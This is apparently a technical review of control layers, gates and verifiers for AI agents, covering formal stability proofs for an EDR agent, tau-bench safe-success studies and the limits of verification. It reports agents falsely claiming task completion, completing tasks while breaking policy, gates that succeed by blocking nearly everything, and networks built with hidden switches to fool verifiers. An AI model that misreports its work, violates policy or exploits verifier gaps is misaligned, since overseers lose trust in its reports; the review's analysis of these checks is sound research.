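The second system protects computers from intruders. Companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on laptops and servers to record suspicious activity and block some of it. In *Stable Agentic Control* (Prinos, Brush and colleagues, 2026), a language-model agent decides what the software records and blocks, but it can only choose from a finite catalogue of actions. The agent works through deterministic tools, which always return the same result for the same input, and the control layer enforces the catalogue at the tools' output. Snehal Antani, a co-author, is chief executive of Horizon3, a security company that sells a product based on this research.

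The tools base their calculations on an attack graph, a map of the steps an intruder could take through the network. They model the contest as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender moves first and the attacker then makes the best possible response.

Suppose a database is worth 100 to an attacker, who has a 60% chance of reaching it through a laptop and a 50% chance through an old server. The attacker picks the laptop, so the expected payoff is 60. If the defender tightens the laptop's policy and reduces the chance there to 20%, the attacker switches to the server, and the expected payoff falls only to 50. If the defender then reduces the server's chance to 10%, the attacker switches back to the laptop, and the expected payoff falls to 20.

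The defender also has to estimate which machines the attacker controls, and the agent has a tool that updates this estimate with Bayes' rule as new data arrive. Prinos and colleagues combine payoff and uncertainty in one Lyapunov function:

$$V(k) = S(k) + \lambda\,\theta(k)$$

S is the attacker's expected payoff, θ is the mean uncertainty, and λ is a positive weight that converts uncertainty into units of payoff. If λ = 20 and uncertainty is measured from 0 to 1, a payoff of 60 and an uncertainty of 0.5 give V = 70. If the payoff falls to 50 and the uncertainty to 0.3, V falls to 56.

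### Why V falls, and when it might not

In each round, V changes by the change in S plus λ times the change in θ. If the agent can choose only policy changes that lower S, and new observations never raise θ, then V falls in every round that has no disturbance. Each condition needs its own justification.

If both routes in the example start with a 60% chance of success, tightening the policy on just one leaves the payoff at 60, because the attacker uses the other. A proof that S falls with every policy change therefore has to exclude ties like this or let the agent change both policies at once. Without either condition, V can fall in that round only if the uncertainty falls.

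A single observation can also raise uncertainty, although entropy, a common measure of uncertainty, never rises on average under Bayes' rule. A defender who is 99% sure that a laptop is clean may be only 50% sure after an alarm. The proof has to account for such increases, for instance by treating them as disturbances.

Adding the two quantities also hides which of them improved. If the payoff rises from 60 to 64 while the uncertainty falls from 0.5 to 0.2, V falls from 70 to 68, even though the attacker now expects to gain more. A company that cares mainly about break-ins should therefore look at S separately.

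An attacker who finds new routes or hides evidence increases V. Prinos and colleagues treat the attacker's actions as the disturbance and prove input-to-state stability. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* treats the language model's own error as the disturbance, so it needs a bound on that error. When the model chooses from a catalogue of permitted actions, the proof can cover every action in it, including poor choices.

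Take an invented network where each round of defence removes half of V and the attacker can add at most 5:

$$V(k+1) \le 0.5\,V(k) + 5$$

From V = 70, the bound falls to 40, 25 and 17.5 in three rounds and approaches 10. But V is bounded on any finite attack graph, even without a defence. If the assets in the network are worth 100 in total, S can't exceed 100, so V can't exceed 120. The theorem is therefore useful only to the extent that its constants bring the bound well below the limit that holds without a defence, and the abstract does not give those constants.

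The catalogue also limits how far V can fall. With only the two policy changes in the first example, S never falls below 20, so V can't converge to zero. The theorem must then use the distance from the best result the catalogue allows, or include a remainder that doesn't shrink to zero.

### What Lean checked

Prinos and colleagues report that Lean checked the composite Lyapunov function with no "sorry" placeholders. The certificate covers controllability, observability from asymmetric sensor data, and input-to-state stability. Two corollaries extend it to any controller and any adversary that choose from their catalogues.

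In textbooks, a system is controllable if some sequence of actions can take it from any state to any other, and observable if its measurements eventually reveal its state. In its announcement of the research, Horizon3 (2026) claims the proofs show that the system gets stronger with every policy change, remains stable when attackers try new tactics, and builds an increasingly accurate picture of the network. The claim about policy changes is much stronger than textbook controllability, which allows bad actions as long as some sequence reaches the target state. Readers would have to check the formal definition to see which of the two Lean verified.

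Lean does not check whether a theorem says what it was meant to say, so people have to. In *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026), about a program that learns finite automata, a coding agent wrote some of the proofs, but human reviewers still had to check what the theorems say.

A proof without gaps can also rest on strong assumptions. For example, a Lean theorem could assume that $V(k+1) \le 0.5\,V(k) + 5$ and conclude that V approaches 10 or less. Lean would check the algebra but not whether any network satisfies the inequality. Prinos and colleagues report that on 282 real enterprise attack graphs "the claims hold with margin", which suggests that at least some of their conditions are numerical and depend on the graph. If so, a company with a new graph has to check them again. Since the tools are deterministic, the control layer could do this before each policy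 change.

### The cyber-defence tests

The 282 graphs are good evidence that the conditions are not unusual. They are not a random sample of company networks, so they don't support the bound that 282 successes in independent random draws would give, which is 95% confidence that at most about 1% of networks fail. Horizon3 says it validated the results on 161 organisations, using data from its own penetration tests (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses). If all the graphs came from those organisations, some organisations supplied more than one.

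A separate test used matched records of attacks and defences. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the controller, the attacker's expected payoff was 59% lower than with a deterministic greedy baseline. The result was the same in all 40 runs, at four settings of the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. In its own 40 runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed within the catalogue but converged to worse payoffs than the best available.

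Forty identical results show that the system is repeatable, but they are no better evidence that it is effective than one result. Horizon3 says the runs reached the same outcome through different sequences of actions, so the model was not just repeating itself. It also reports that the system needed about three rounds on average, and that 97.7% of the improvement often came in the first. If so, the quality of the first choice matters more to a customer than a theorem about what happens over many rounds.

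A comparison with a greedy program doesn't show how much better a defence could be. *Structured but Fragile* (2026), a study of language models in security decisions, has a more informative design. It compares the models' defence plans with both the exact solution of the Stackelberg game and simpler rules, in 27 combinations of attack graph and budget. One of those rules picks the controls that appear on the most edges of the graph, regardless of how well they work. The models in that study never receive the numbers that the optimiser uses, whereas the agent of Prinos and colleagues can use a tool to calculate the best response.

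That tool makes it hard to tell how much the language model contributes. The abstract doesn't report how the model compares with two simpler programs. The first would always follow the tool's highest-ranked suggestion. If it also reduced the payoff by 59%, the model would be adding nothing to the result. The second would pick from the catalogue at random, which would show how much of the improvement comes from the catalogue alone.

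### What the certificate assumes about the network

| Premise | Who must make it true | Did the reported tests examine it? | If it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can change settings only through the catalogue | Engineers who connect the agent | Yes, no run left the catalogue | The agent can take actions the proof does not cover |
| Every catalogue entry is acceptable to the company | The company's security staff | Only for its effect on attackers | The layer carries out a harmful change |
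| The graph contains the routes attackers can use | Whoever maps the network and updates the map | The graphs are real, but a calculation on a graph can't find its missing routes | The attacker's true payoff exceeds S |
| The payoffs and chances of success are accurate | Whoever estimates them | Partly, through the attack and defence records | The tools may recommend the wrong change |
| The sensor model is accurate | The EDR maker and the defenders | Partly, through the same records | θ can fall while the estimate gets worse |
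| The attacker stays within the adversary catalogue | Nobody can ensure this | Only for the attacks tried | The bound on V no longer follows |

The two corollaries differ in the last row because the company can force its own agent, but not an intruder, to choose from a catalogue. The theorem covers every sequence of catalogued attacks, including untried ones, but not an attack missing from the catalogue, such as one that uses an unknown flaw in the EDR software. Horizon3's claim that the system remains stable when attackers try new tactics is therefore justified only for new sequences of catalogued attacks.

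The sensor premise can fail without any visible sign. Suppose a laptop has a 50% chance of being compromised, and its sensor reports "clean" 90% of the time if the laptop is clean and 20% of the time if it is compromised. After three independent "clean" reports, the defender calculates a 1% chance of compromise. But if an intruder who controls the laptop can make the sensor always report "clean", the correct probability is 58%. The attacker has lowered both the defender's uncertainty and V by interfering with the evidence.

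### A guarantee for every agent

Prinos and colleagues conclude from the Haiku runs that the system's stability does not depend on the controller's capability. As with some other layers, the proof doesn't depend on how the agent chooses, so a company can replace the model and keep the proof. An attacker who plants an instruction in a log also can't make the agent carry out an action outside the catalogue. The Haiku runs are weak evidence, though, because if the layer rejects everything outside the catalogue, staying within it tests the layer's code and reveals little about the model.

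The objection is that a theorem true of every controller is also true of the worst one. For example, if the certificate covers Haiku, and Haiku converged to a worse payoff than the best available, then the certificate can't guarantee the best available defence. The 59% improvement was measured on Sonnet with these tools and records, so a company that changes the model has to measure it again.

The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on the worst sequence of choices the catalogue allows. If "no change" is an entry, the agent can choose it forever and the attacker's payoff never falls. If it isn't, the agent has to keep changing settings even after it has found the best ones. An operator could calculate the attacker's payoff under the worst permitted choices. If that payoff is acceptable, the operator doesn't need to trust the model; otherwise, the operator depends on the model's judgment,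 which the proof excludes by design.

The objection limits what a buyer can conclude from the theorem, but doesn't refute it. Horizon3 advertises policy changes with "no risk of regression". On the graphs it tested, every change improved the defender's position by the model's measure. But S and θ contain no term for the work that a policy interrupts. Disconnecting every computer would reduce the attacker's payoff to zero, and only the choice of catalogue entries rules out that kind of defence.

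Language models do make mistakes of this kind in security work. *OpenSec* (2026) tested four models as incident responders, with 40 episodes each. GPT-5.2 took containment action, meant to stop an attack from spreading, in every episode, with a false-positive rate of 82.5%. It acted at step 4, before it had gathered enough evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took containment action in 62.5% of episodes, with a false-positive rate of 45%. Whenever the models acted, they had correctly identified the real threat, but they often acted against harmless targets as well. *OpenSec* tested different models on a different job, so its numbers don't transfer to the catalogue system, but a falling V would not reveal mistaken actions like these.

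Designers could add a term for disruption to V, but they would need a new proof. Tightening a policy often lowers the attacker's payoff but also interrupts more legitimate work, so a change that lowers the old V could raise the new one.

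## Does blocking unsafe actions make the whole task safe?

A customer asks a shop's agent to exchange a pair of shoes, and the agent proposes the exchange without asking for confirmation. The control layer blocks the exchange. The agent may then ask the customer and complete the exchange properly. It may give up, which breaks no rule but leaves the customer with the wrong shoes. Or it may complete the exchange while breaking some other rule that the layer doesn't check. The layer blocks the same unsafe action in all three cases, so we can't use a theorem that it always does so to predict which one will happen.

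Researchers who study this question split the success rate, the share of tasks completed, into two parts:

$$\text{success rate} = \text{safe success rate} + \text{unsafe success rate}$$

A safe success is a completed task with no violation at any point. A layer that blocks every violation of a policy prevents unsafe success under that policy, but it doesn't guarantee any safe successes. Ray's theorem about gates guarantees that a compliant agent gets through, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent will become compliant after being blocked.

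### Many rejections, few safe successes

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured both parts on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline and shop customers. A task counts as completed if the final database matches the correct one. They ran 50 airline and 115 retail tasks three times each for every combination of two small open models and three designs, for 2,970 episodes. In the first design, the model calls the tools directly. The second adds a planner and a verifier that checks each proposal for general correctness. The third also gives the verifier explicit policy rules. After a rejection, the agent receives the reason and tries again.

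| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Of all tasks, completed safely | Completed, verifier with policy | Of all tasks, completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe success stayed below 5% in eleven of the twelve combinations of model, design and task type, and reached 5.3% in the other. It was just as rare without a verifier, so the verifier neither caused nor solved the problem.

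The paper also reports that verifiers intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions. Its introduction and conclusion describe this as a share of episodes, but the results section defines it as a share of proposals, 94.1% for GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks. That figure must leave out most violations. An audit script flagged details that the agent had made up in 93.7% of this model's retail episodes, which means at least 624 of the 690 episodes with a verifier. If the verifier had blocked 94.1% of all violations, it would have rejected about 16 proposals for each one it let through, or about 10,000 across these episodes. The paper reports fewer than 2,600 rejections in the whole study. The 94.1% probably covers only the rules in the verifier's instructions.

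The layer in this experiment also differs from those in the theorems in two ways. Its verifier was the same language model as the agent, so it could make mistakes, perhaps in the same places as the agent. The layer also did not strictly enforce a policy, because after three rejections in one turn it accepted the last proposal. This rule explains little of the result, since it applied in only 28 episodes, and ending those episodes instead would have turned only one success into a failure.

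Sah and colleagues report recovery rates after a block ranging from nearly zero to 21%, counting any later success as a recovery, whether or not it was safe. But even episodes with no rejections or tool errors succeeded only 21.3% of the time, compared with 18.7% for episodes with rejections but no tool errors. The low recovery rates seem to reflect how rarely the agents succeeded overall, more than any special difficulty with being blocked.

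The "tax" in the title is the extra computation. Episodes with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, though the planner, which also ran at every turn, used some of the extra tokens.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, calls this the most consequential empirical finding but warns that it rests on one study and needs replication. The review attributes the finding to agents taking other unsafe routes after a block. The runs without a verifier are evidence against that explanation, because nothing was blocked in them and every successful run by GPT-OSS-20B still contained a violation.

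### Preventing damage that the agent cannot undo

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found in *Reason Less, Verify More* that blocking can raise task success. They used the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The booking tools in these tasks carry out any well-formed call, even one that the policy forbids, so an agent can wrongly cancel a ticket without getting an error message. In 78% of the failures they observed with a small model, the database ended up wrong and no tool returned an error.

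Four short programs, called gates, sit in front of the tools. They check whether a booking may be cancelled, whether baggage charges are right, whether the number of passengers stays the same, and whether the agent has read a record before changing it.

| Agent | Runs per condition | Completed without gates | Completed with gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, repeated | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% |
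| GPT-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% |

For GPT-4o mini, 25 of the 31 additional successes in the first experiment came from tasks in which a gate blocked something. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26% of tasks in all five attempts, up from 8%. The GPT-5.2 result is weaker evidence, because nobody has repeated it and its confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points.

Almost all of the gain came from the cancellation gate, which blocked 161 calls, all correctly. The baggage gate was right in only 2 of its 42 blocks, so a deterministic gate can also enforce a mistake consistently. In one task, a gate kept blocking the agent, which never found a permitted way forward and failed all five times. The gates also let a call through if they crash.

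The two studies differ mainly in what the blocked violations would have done. A wrongful cancellation ruins the final database, so blocking it keeps success possible, but a skipped confirmation can leave the database correct. Blocking that violation can't raise the success rate, and it lowers the rate if the agent doesn't go back and ask. Reddy and colleagues gained nothing on retail tasks, where the tools already refuse many forbidden calls. Success went from 40 to 37 of 64 runs, partly because of a mistake in a gate. They also scored only the final database, so their gains are in successful runs, whether or not those runs were safe.

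### Safe success under fixed rules

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) measured safe success under a deterministic gate. Their program uses a language model to turn a written policy into rules, checks the rules for defects, and then enforces them within microseconds without calling a model. They judged violations by a separate, hand-written set of rules.

| Agent and tasks | Completed, no gate | Completed safely, no gate | Completed, gate | Completed safely, gate |
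|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B, airline | 39.2% | 32.4% | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-4-26B, retail | 52.4% | 41.0% | 50.2% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, airline | 22.8% | 18.4% | 46.8% | 46.8% |

With the gate, the agent completed slightly fewer retail tasks, but it completed more of them safely. Without the gate, 52 of its 239 successes contained a violation, in most cases a second change made on a single "yes" from the customer. If the confirmation rule is read to let one "yes" cover several announced changes, the safe success rate without the gate was already 47.1%, and the gate's improvement almost disappears.

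With the gate, the Llama agent made only 28 changes in 250 episodes, although its result looks like the best of the three. It completed 117 tasks, so it changed nothing in at least 89 of them. The benchmark counts these as successes because the airline should refuse some requests, and the database should then stay as it was. A gate that stops an agent from doing almost anything can score well on such tasks.

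One remedy is to test agents on both risky and harmless requests. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) replays the same choice of actions in two versions of a task that differ in one fact, such as whether an approval exists. It measures safe completion in the risky version and ordinary success in the harmless one, so an agent can't score well by doing nothing.

### False completions and safe stops

An agent can also fail a task and report that it succeeded. *ADF-EA* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with simulated devices. Its control layer holds a contract for each thing a device can do that specifies when the agent may request it, what effect it should have, what evidence proves the effect, and what to do if something goes wrong. A device's acknowledgment of a command does not count as evidence. The layer accepts the agent's claim that it finished only if evidence supports every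 part of the task.

In one test, an agent had to operate a light, a door and a lock on the way out of a room. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash attempted this 18 times with the control layer and 18 times without it. The task was possible in nine runs of each set. The agent had the same written rules in both sets.

| Outcome | Without the layer | With the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Possible tasks completed | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
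| False claims of completion | 6 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Commands to unavailable devices | 7 | 0 |
| Calls to the language model | 89 | 118 |

A second model, GLM-5.3 MAX, also completed all nine possible tasks both with and without the layer. With the layer, its false claims fell from 6 of 18 to 0 of 16, excluding two interrupted runs. The zeros mostly confirm that the layer works as designed, since it rejects claims without evidence. The layer also didn't stop either model from completing a possible task, which is more informative, though nine runs per model is a small sample.

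The best possible result in the nine impossible runs is a safe failure, which DeepSeek achieved in all nine. Li and colleagues also prove that some tasks force a choice between safety and completion. Suppose an agent sends a payment and the connection drops before a reply arrives. If the payment went through, sending it again pays twice. If it didn't, the agent can only complete the task by sending it again. When no further observation can distinguish the two cases, the agent has to act the same way in both, so no controller can guarantee that it never pays twice, never falsely reports success, and always eventually completes the task. Better reasoning by the agent doesn't solve this problem, but it can be solved by having the bank recognise duplicate payments.

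In a similar situation created in a simulated household, an agent put an object into a cabinet or box, but the sensors returned no evidence that the object was inside. Across three runs, the layer blocked all four attempts to repeat the action, and the agent eventually stopped with the container still open. The agent broke no rules but completed none of the three tasks.

In a scripted comparison without language models, the results for *ADF-EA* and a rival method, Verified Tool Calls, depended largely on whether success meant only reaching the physical goal or also avoiding forbidden commands. Both methods reached the goal in all 14 situations where completion was possible, but *ADF-EA* avoided forbidden commands in all 14 and Verified Tool Calls in only 4. In another situation, the goal required three commands but the task allowed only two. Verified Tool Calls sent the third and reached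 the goal, while *ADF-EA* stopped without reaching it.

*ADF-EA* proves that every completion its layer accepts is genuine, provided that the contracts are correct, the evidence is sound and current, and every command passes through the layer. Like the theorems about blocked actions, this one does not guarantee that the agent will complete anything. The proof covers the abstract rules but not every path through the program, and the tests used no real devices.

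### What carries over to stronger agents

The safe success rates in *The Verifier Tax* almost certainly do not describe current agents, and even model size is a poor guide to performance. In newer tests by Sankar and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B completed 84.9% of τ²-bench tasks without a guard. GLM-4-9B, a model of similar size, had completed 28.7% of airline tasks and 4.9% of retail tasks on the older benchmark.

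He and colleagues tested a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, in a study published in November 2026. The table compares the model's results with no guard, with AgentSpec (an existing rule-based monitor), and with Soteria (their verified plan and monitor).

| Tasks | Completed, no guard | Completed safely, no guard | Completed safely, AgentSpec | Completed safely, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
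| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 37.7% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon (long office and file tasks) | 30.2% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% |

Even a strong model breaks rules while completing tasks, and a monitor does not reliably help. Opus completed fewer retail tasks safely with AgentSpec than with no guard at all. It did much better with Soteria. Soteria's plans probably helped, but the experiments don't isolate their contribution, because they add its monitor last and never run it without a plan. On the 43 Toolathlon tasks, Soteria eliminated violations but reduced the number of tasks Opus completed from 13, 5 of them safely, to 8, all safely.

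Of these tests, Sankar and colleagues' test of the LeanGuard layer comes closest to strict enforcement backed by a proof. Across five Qwen models, success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the layer refused calls without explanation. When it also gave the reason and a hint, success was 70.9%, not significantly different from running without a guard. Forbidden calls had changed the database in at least 28 of 1,390 unguarded episodes, about 2%, so there was little damage to prevent. Only 5.5% of the refused actions later went through in a corrected form, or 9.1% with the hint. But overall success hardly fell, so most refused actions were probably unnecessary for the task, and the low recovery rate does not by itself show that blocking stops agents from completing their tasks.

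Two other tests include more recent models. In *Sapien* (2026), four models completed 43 of 80 Toolathlon runs under an automatically written policy, compared with 45 without one. Claude Opus 5 completed two fewer of its 20 tasks with a policy than without one. Many of the failures under a policy occurred because it was based on wrong assumptions about the data or the workflow, which a more capable agent cannot correct. *AgentFaultBench* (2026) tests recovery from faulty tools rather than from blocked actions. Extra feedback raised GPT-4o mini from 24 to 34 successes in 48 attempts but made almost no difference to GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5, which already succeeded in about three quarters of theirs. All the attempts came from three related tasks, so this is only weak evidence that strong agents need less help to recover. None of these tests includes the strongest public models of December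 2026.

A more capable agent can more often find a permitted way to complete a task, but it can also do harm that no check on tool calls covers. In Sankar and colleagues' customer-service and travel tests, attacks that aimed to make the agent write something harmful in its reply succeeded in 41.0% of episodes without the layer and 30.2% with it.

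## Where does the physical world depart from the model?

The cart from the earlier example stays behind its stand-off line, half a metre from the wall, because the layer limits its speed to v = 2h. The proof assumes that the layer has the exact current value of h and that the wheels turn at the commanded speed. We can break these assumptions one at a time with an agent that always requests full speed.

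### The cart with faults

**Late readings.** Suppose the layer calculates the limit from an old measurement. The cart starts at h = 1, and the earlier readings were also 1.

| Step k | h[k] with current readings (m) | Readings one step old (m) | Readings two steps old (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.640 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 4 | 0.410 | 0.320 | 0.240 |
| 6 | 0.262 | 0.168 | 0.040 |
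| 7 | 0.210 | 0.122 | −0.008 |
| 8 | 0.168 | 0.088 | −0.032 |
| 9 | 0.134 | 0.064 | −0.040 |

When the readings are two steps old, the cart crosses the line at step 7. Two steps later, the layer receives the first negative reading and sets the speed to zero. By then the cart is 4 cm past the line.

With readings one step old, the cart never crosses. If the last step left at least half the margin, the old reading is at most 2h[k], so the cart moves at most 0.2 × 2h[k] = 0.4h[k] and keeps at least 60% of its margin. That is more than half, so by induction the margin never reaches zero. The barrier condition still fails, because the cart loses a quarter of its margin between steps 1 and 2 and the condition allows only a fifth.

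The delay the cart can tolerate depends on γ, the fraction of the margin that a step may use up. With readings one step old, the cart stays behind the line forever only if γ is at most 1/4. With readings two steps old, γ must be at most 4/27, or about 0.148. The cart's γ is 0.2, which meets the first limit but not the second.

**False readings.** If the sensor reads 0.1 m too far, the layer allows a speed of 2(h + 0.1). Once this limit is below full speed, the cart follows

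$$h[k+1] + 0.1 = 0.8\,(h[k] + 0.1)$$

The system crosses the line at step 11 and slowly approaches a point 0.1 m past it. The logged margin shrinks by at most a fifth per step and never becomes negative, exactly as in a safe run. Nobody can find this fault from the layer's records, because they come from the same sensor.

If the wheels turn 10% faster than commanded, each step uses 22% of the remaining margin instead of 20%. This breaks the barrier condition at every step, but the cart never reaches the line. It would not cross the line even if the wheels turned at five times the commanded speed. With γ = 1 there is no such slack, and the same 10% error carries the cart 1.2 cm past the line.

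Faults that are harmless separately can cause a violation together. Wheels that are 50% too fast use up 30% of the margin per step, so they never take the cart over the line by themselves. Readings that are one step old don't either. With both faults, the cart crosses the line at step 6 and stops 1.2 cm past it. An engineer who tested each fault alone would miss this violation.

### Between the steps

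A discrete-time model describes the plant only at the steps. A robot that moves at 2 m/s and checks its position every 0.1 seconds travels 20 cm between checks. If it is 5 cm in front of a pillar that is 10 cm thick, then in the model it is 5 cm behind the pillar one step later. If h is the distance to the pillar's surface, h is 5 cm at both steps, so the barrier condition holds even though a real robot would have hit the pillar.

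Many engineers start from the other end. They design a filter for continuous time, where the optimisation is often easier, and then run it in steps. The continuous-time rule limits the rate at which the margin may shrink, for some positive constant α:

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

The proof requires the layer to recalculate its command at every instant. A real layer calculates a command, holds it until the next step, and has checked only the first instant of that interval. Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations...*, show how this can go wrong. They used a small quadrotor that could move only up and down, with a filter that was meant to keep it off the floor. Writing z for its height in metres and s for its vertical speed, the margin was

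$$h = 1 - 1.31\,(z - 1.125)^2 - 4s^2$$

and it changes at the rate

$$\dot h = -2.62\,(z-1.125)\,s - 8\,s\,\dot s$$

The motors affect this rate only through the acceleration $\dot s$, which the formula multiplies by s. When the quadrotor is momentarily at rest, s is zero, so the rate is zero whatever the motors do. The filter then accepts every command, even one to accelerate downwards from a hover at the lowest permitted height, about 25 cm.

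If the filter recalculated instantly, it would correct the command as soon as the quadrotor began to fall. In the experiment, the next decision came 0.167 seconds later. The unsafe controller reduced the thrust by 5% of the quadrotor's weight, enough for it to fall about 7 mm in that time.

On the real quadrotor, the filtered command jumped rapidly between 14% of the weight downwards and 37% upwards, which engineers call chattering, and the quadrotor left the safe set. A simulated version with a one-millisecond step also chattered and left its safe set, so a short step does not reliably prevent these failures. Brunke and colleagues tried three changes to the filter, which reduced or removed the chattering. When one of these changes replaced the safe set with a smaller one, the quadrotor briefly left the smaller set but stayed inside the original. Brunke and colleagues suggest that it could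 have left the smaller set because of either an inaccurate model or the long step, but the experiment cannot determine which.

### Models fitted to data, and parts that wear out

When engineers have no equations for a plant, they often fit a model to recorded data and then learn a barrier function from that model. He et al. warn that the errors from the two stages compound, as the cart's two faults did.

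A fitted model can be good enough for its task without a known bound on its error. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned to play in a simulation fitted to data. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. The developers approximated it with three extra springs, and the robot can beat most people. Nobody has proved a bound on how far the springs' behaviour can differ from the rubber's. The lack of a bound hardly matters in table tennis, where the worst outcome is a lost point, but a safety proof needs one.

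Wear can also make a correct model wrong. The car in the earlier example travels at 20 m/s and stops in 25 metres if its brakes can decelerate it at 8 m/s². If wear reduces that to 6 m/s², the car needs 33 metres. A layer that still uses the old figure may start braking 25 metres from a wall, and the car then hits the wall at 10 m/s. The safety proof remains correct, but it assumes a deceleration that the worn brakes can no longer produce.

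### Numbers that computers round

Most of the proofs so far treat quantities such as distances and speeds as real numbers. Computers usually store them as floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round the result of each operation. In the common 64-bit format, $2^{53}+1$ rounds to $2^{53}$. Calculated from left to right, $2^{53}+1-2^{53}$ therefore gives 0, while $2^{53}-2^{53}+1$ gives 1. A program that divides a sum among several processors may add the numbers in a different order each time it runs, so its result can vary between runs.

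*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two meanings of soundness for programs that verify neural networks. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's exact real-number output, and practically sound if they contain every output that the deployed network can compute. Szász and colleagues prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness.

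They also built networks that exploit the gap. Each recognises handwritten digits but contains a hidden switch, a sum like the one above whose result depends on the number format or the order of addition. One network classified 98.11% of test images correctly with 64-bit numbers and 0.11% with 32-bit numbers. Another, run on a graphics processor with PyTorch, classified 0.11% correctly when the program processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten at a time.

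Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, to see whether they would detect the bad behaviour.

| Hidden switch | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|
| Number format | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy to detect | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 10 of 10 |

The hardest switch never activated in the eight environments tested, but some permitted orders of addition would activate it, so a sound verifier has to cover those orders too.

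These networks were built to deceive verifiers, so the results do not show that verifiers often make mistakes about ordinary ones. The results matter most when a network comes from an untrusted supplier, but also when a check passes with almost no margin. Similar mistakes could affect the neural barrier functions described earlier, since engineers verify some of them with linear bounds like the ones in this test. For the cart, a margin of one centimetre is far larger than any rounding error in calculating 2h.

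Rounding can make even a simple layer behave differently from a model that uses real numbers. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3, so a payments gate with a cap of 0.30 euros would block a transfer of 0.20 euros after one of 0.10, although the total exactly reaches the cap. A gate that counts whole cents does not have this problem. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk mostly about large AI models, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says that if you treat floating-point numbers as real ones, "your conclusions will be completely irrelevant", which is too strong as a general rule.

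### Events and harms that nobody wrote down

The cart's equation has no term for a person who bumps into it. If someone pushes the cart 30 cm forward when h is 0.2, it ends up 10 cm past the line, even with perfect sensors and wheels. Engineers can add a disturbance term for pushes, but they first have to anticipate them and assume a maximum strength.

The rule can also omit the harm itself. With γ = 1, the cart travels at full speed and stops abruptly on the line. If it is carrying boiling soup, the soup may scald someone. The cart still satisfies the rule, because h measures only the distance to the line. This can happen even when the model of the cart's movement is perfectly accurate, and better sensors would not prevent it.

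### Bugs in systems with proofs

Software offers some evidence about which of these problems occur in practice. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each stores copies of data on several servers and must keep them consistent when servers crash or messages are lost. The researchers read the code, tested it with faulty networks and disks, and found 16 bugs.

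| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, the code that connects the proved program to the network and disk | 11 | A specially written request made the server execute several commands instead of one |
| Specification | 2 | The specification did not require the server to execute each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported that incorrect programs had passed when the prover had crashed |
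| Proved protocols | 0 | None |

Fonseca and colleagues found no mistakes in the verified protocols in more than eight months of searching, although they looked specifically for them. In four similar systems without proofs, users and developers had reported 12 protocol bugs within a year, with at least one in each system. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the counts directly, because the unproved systems were much larger and had many users. Still, this is good evidence that the proofs prevented the kind of error they covered.

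Most of the shim-layer bugs came from false assumptions about the surrounding system. Chapar's algorithm required a network that delivers each message exactly once, but its servers used a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages, so an old update could overwrite a newer one. Verdi's server deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps could destroy data. Nine of the 11 bugs could make a server crash or hang.

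One of these bugs occurred in code generated automatically from the proved source. A function in Verdi called itself once for each log entry that another server was missing. When that server was more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of stack memory and crashed. The proof did not model stack memory, so Fonseca and colleagues count the bug under the shim layer. "No bugs in the proved protocols" therefore does not mean that the proved code always ran correctly.

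The specification bugs show how an incorrect program can pass verification. IronFleet contained code to discard duplicate requests. Fonseca and colleagues disabled it by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification, although a request resent after a lost reply could now be executed twice. IronFleet's developers knew that the specification allowed this and did not consider it a bug, since they thought an application could discard duplicates itself. Even so, a developer who assumed that the proof covered duplicates would have been wrong. In Chapar, a test meant to check that a photo had arrived before the post announcing it checked the post twice instead, so it could never fail.

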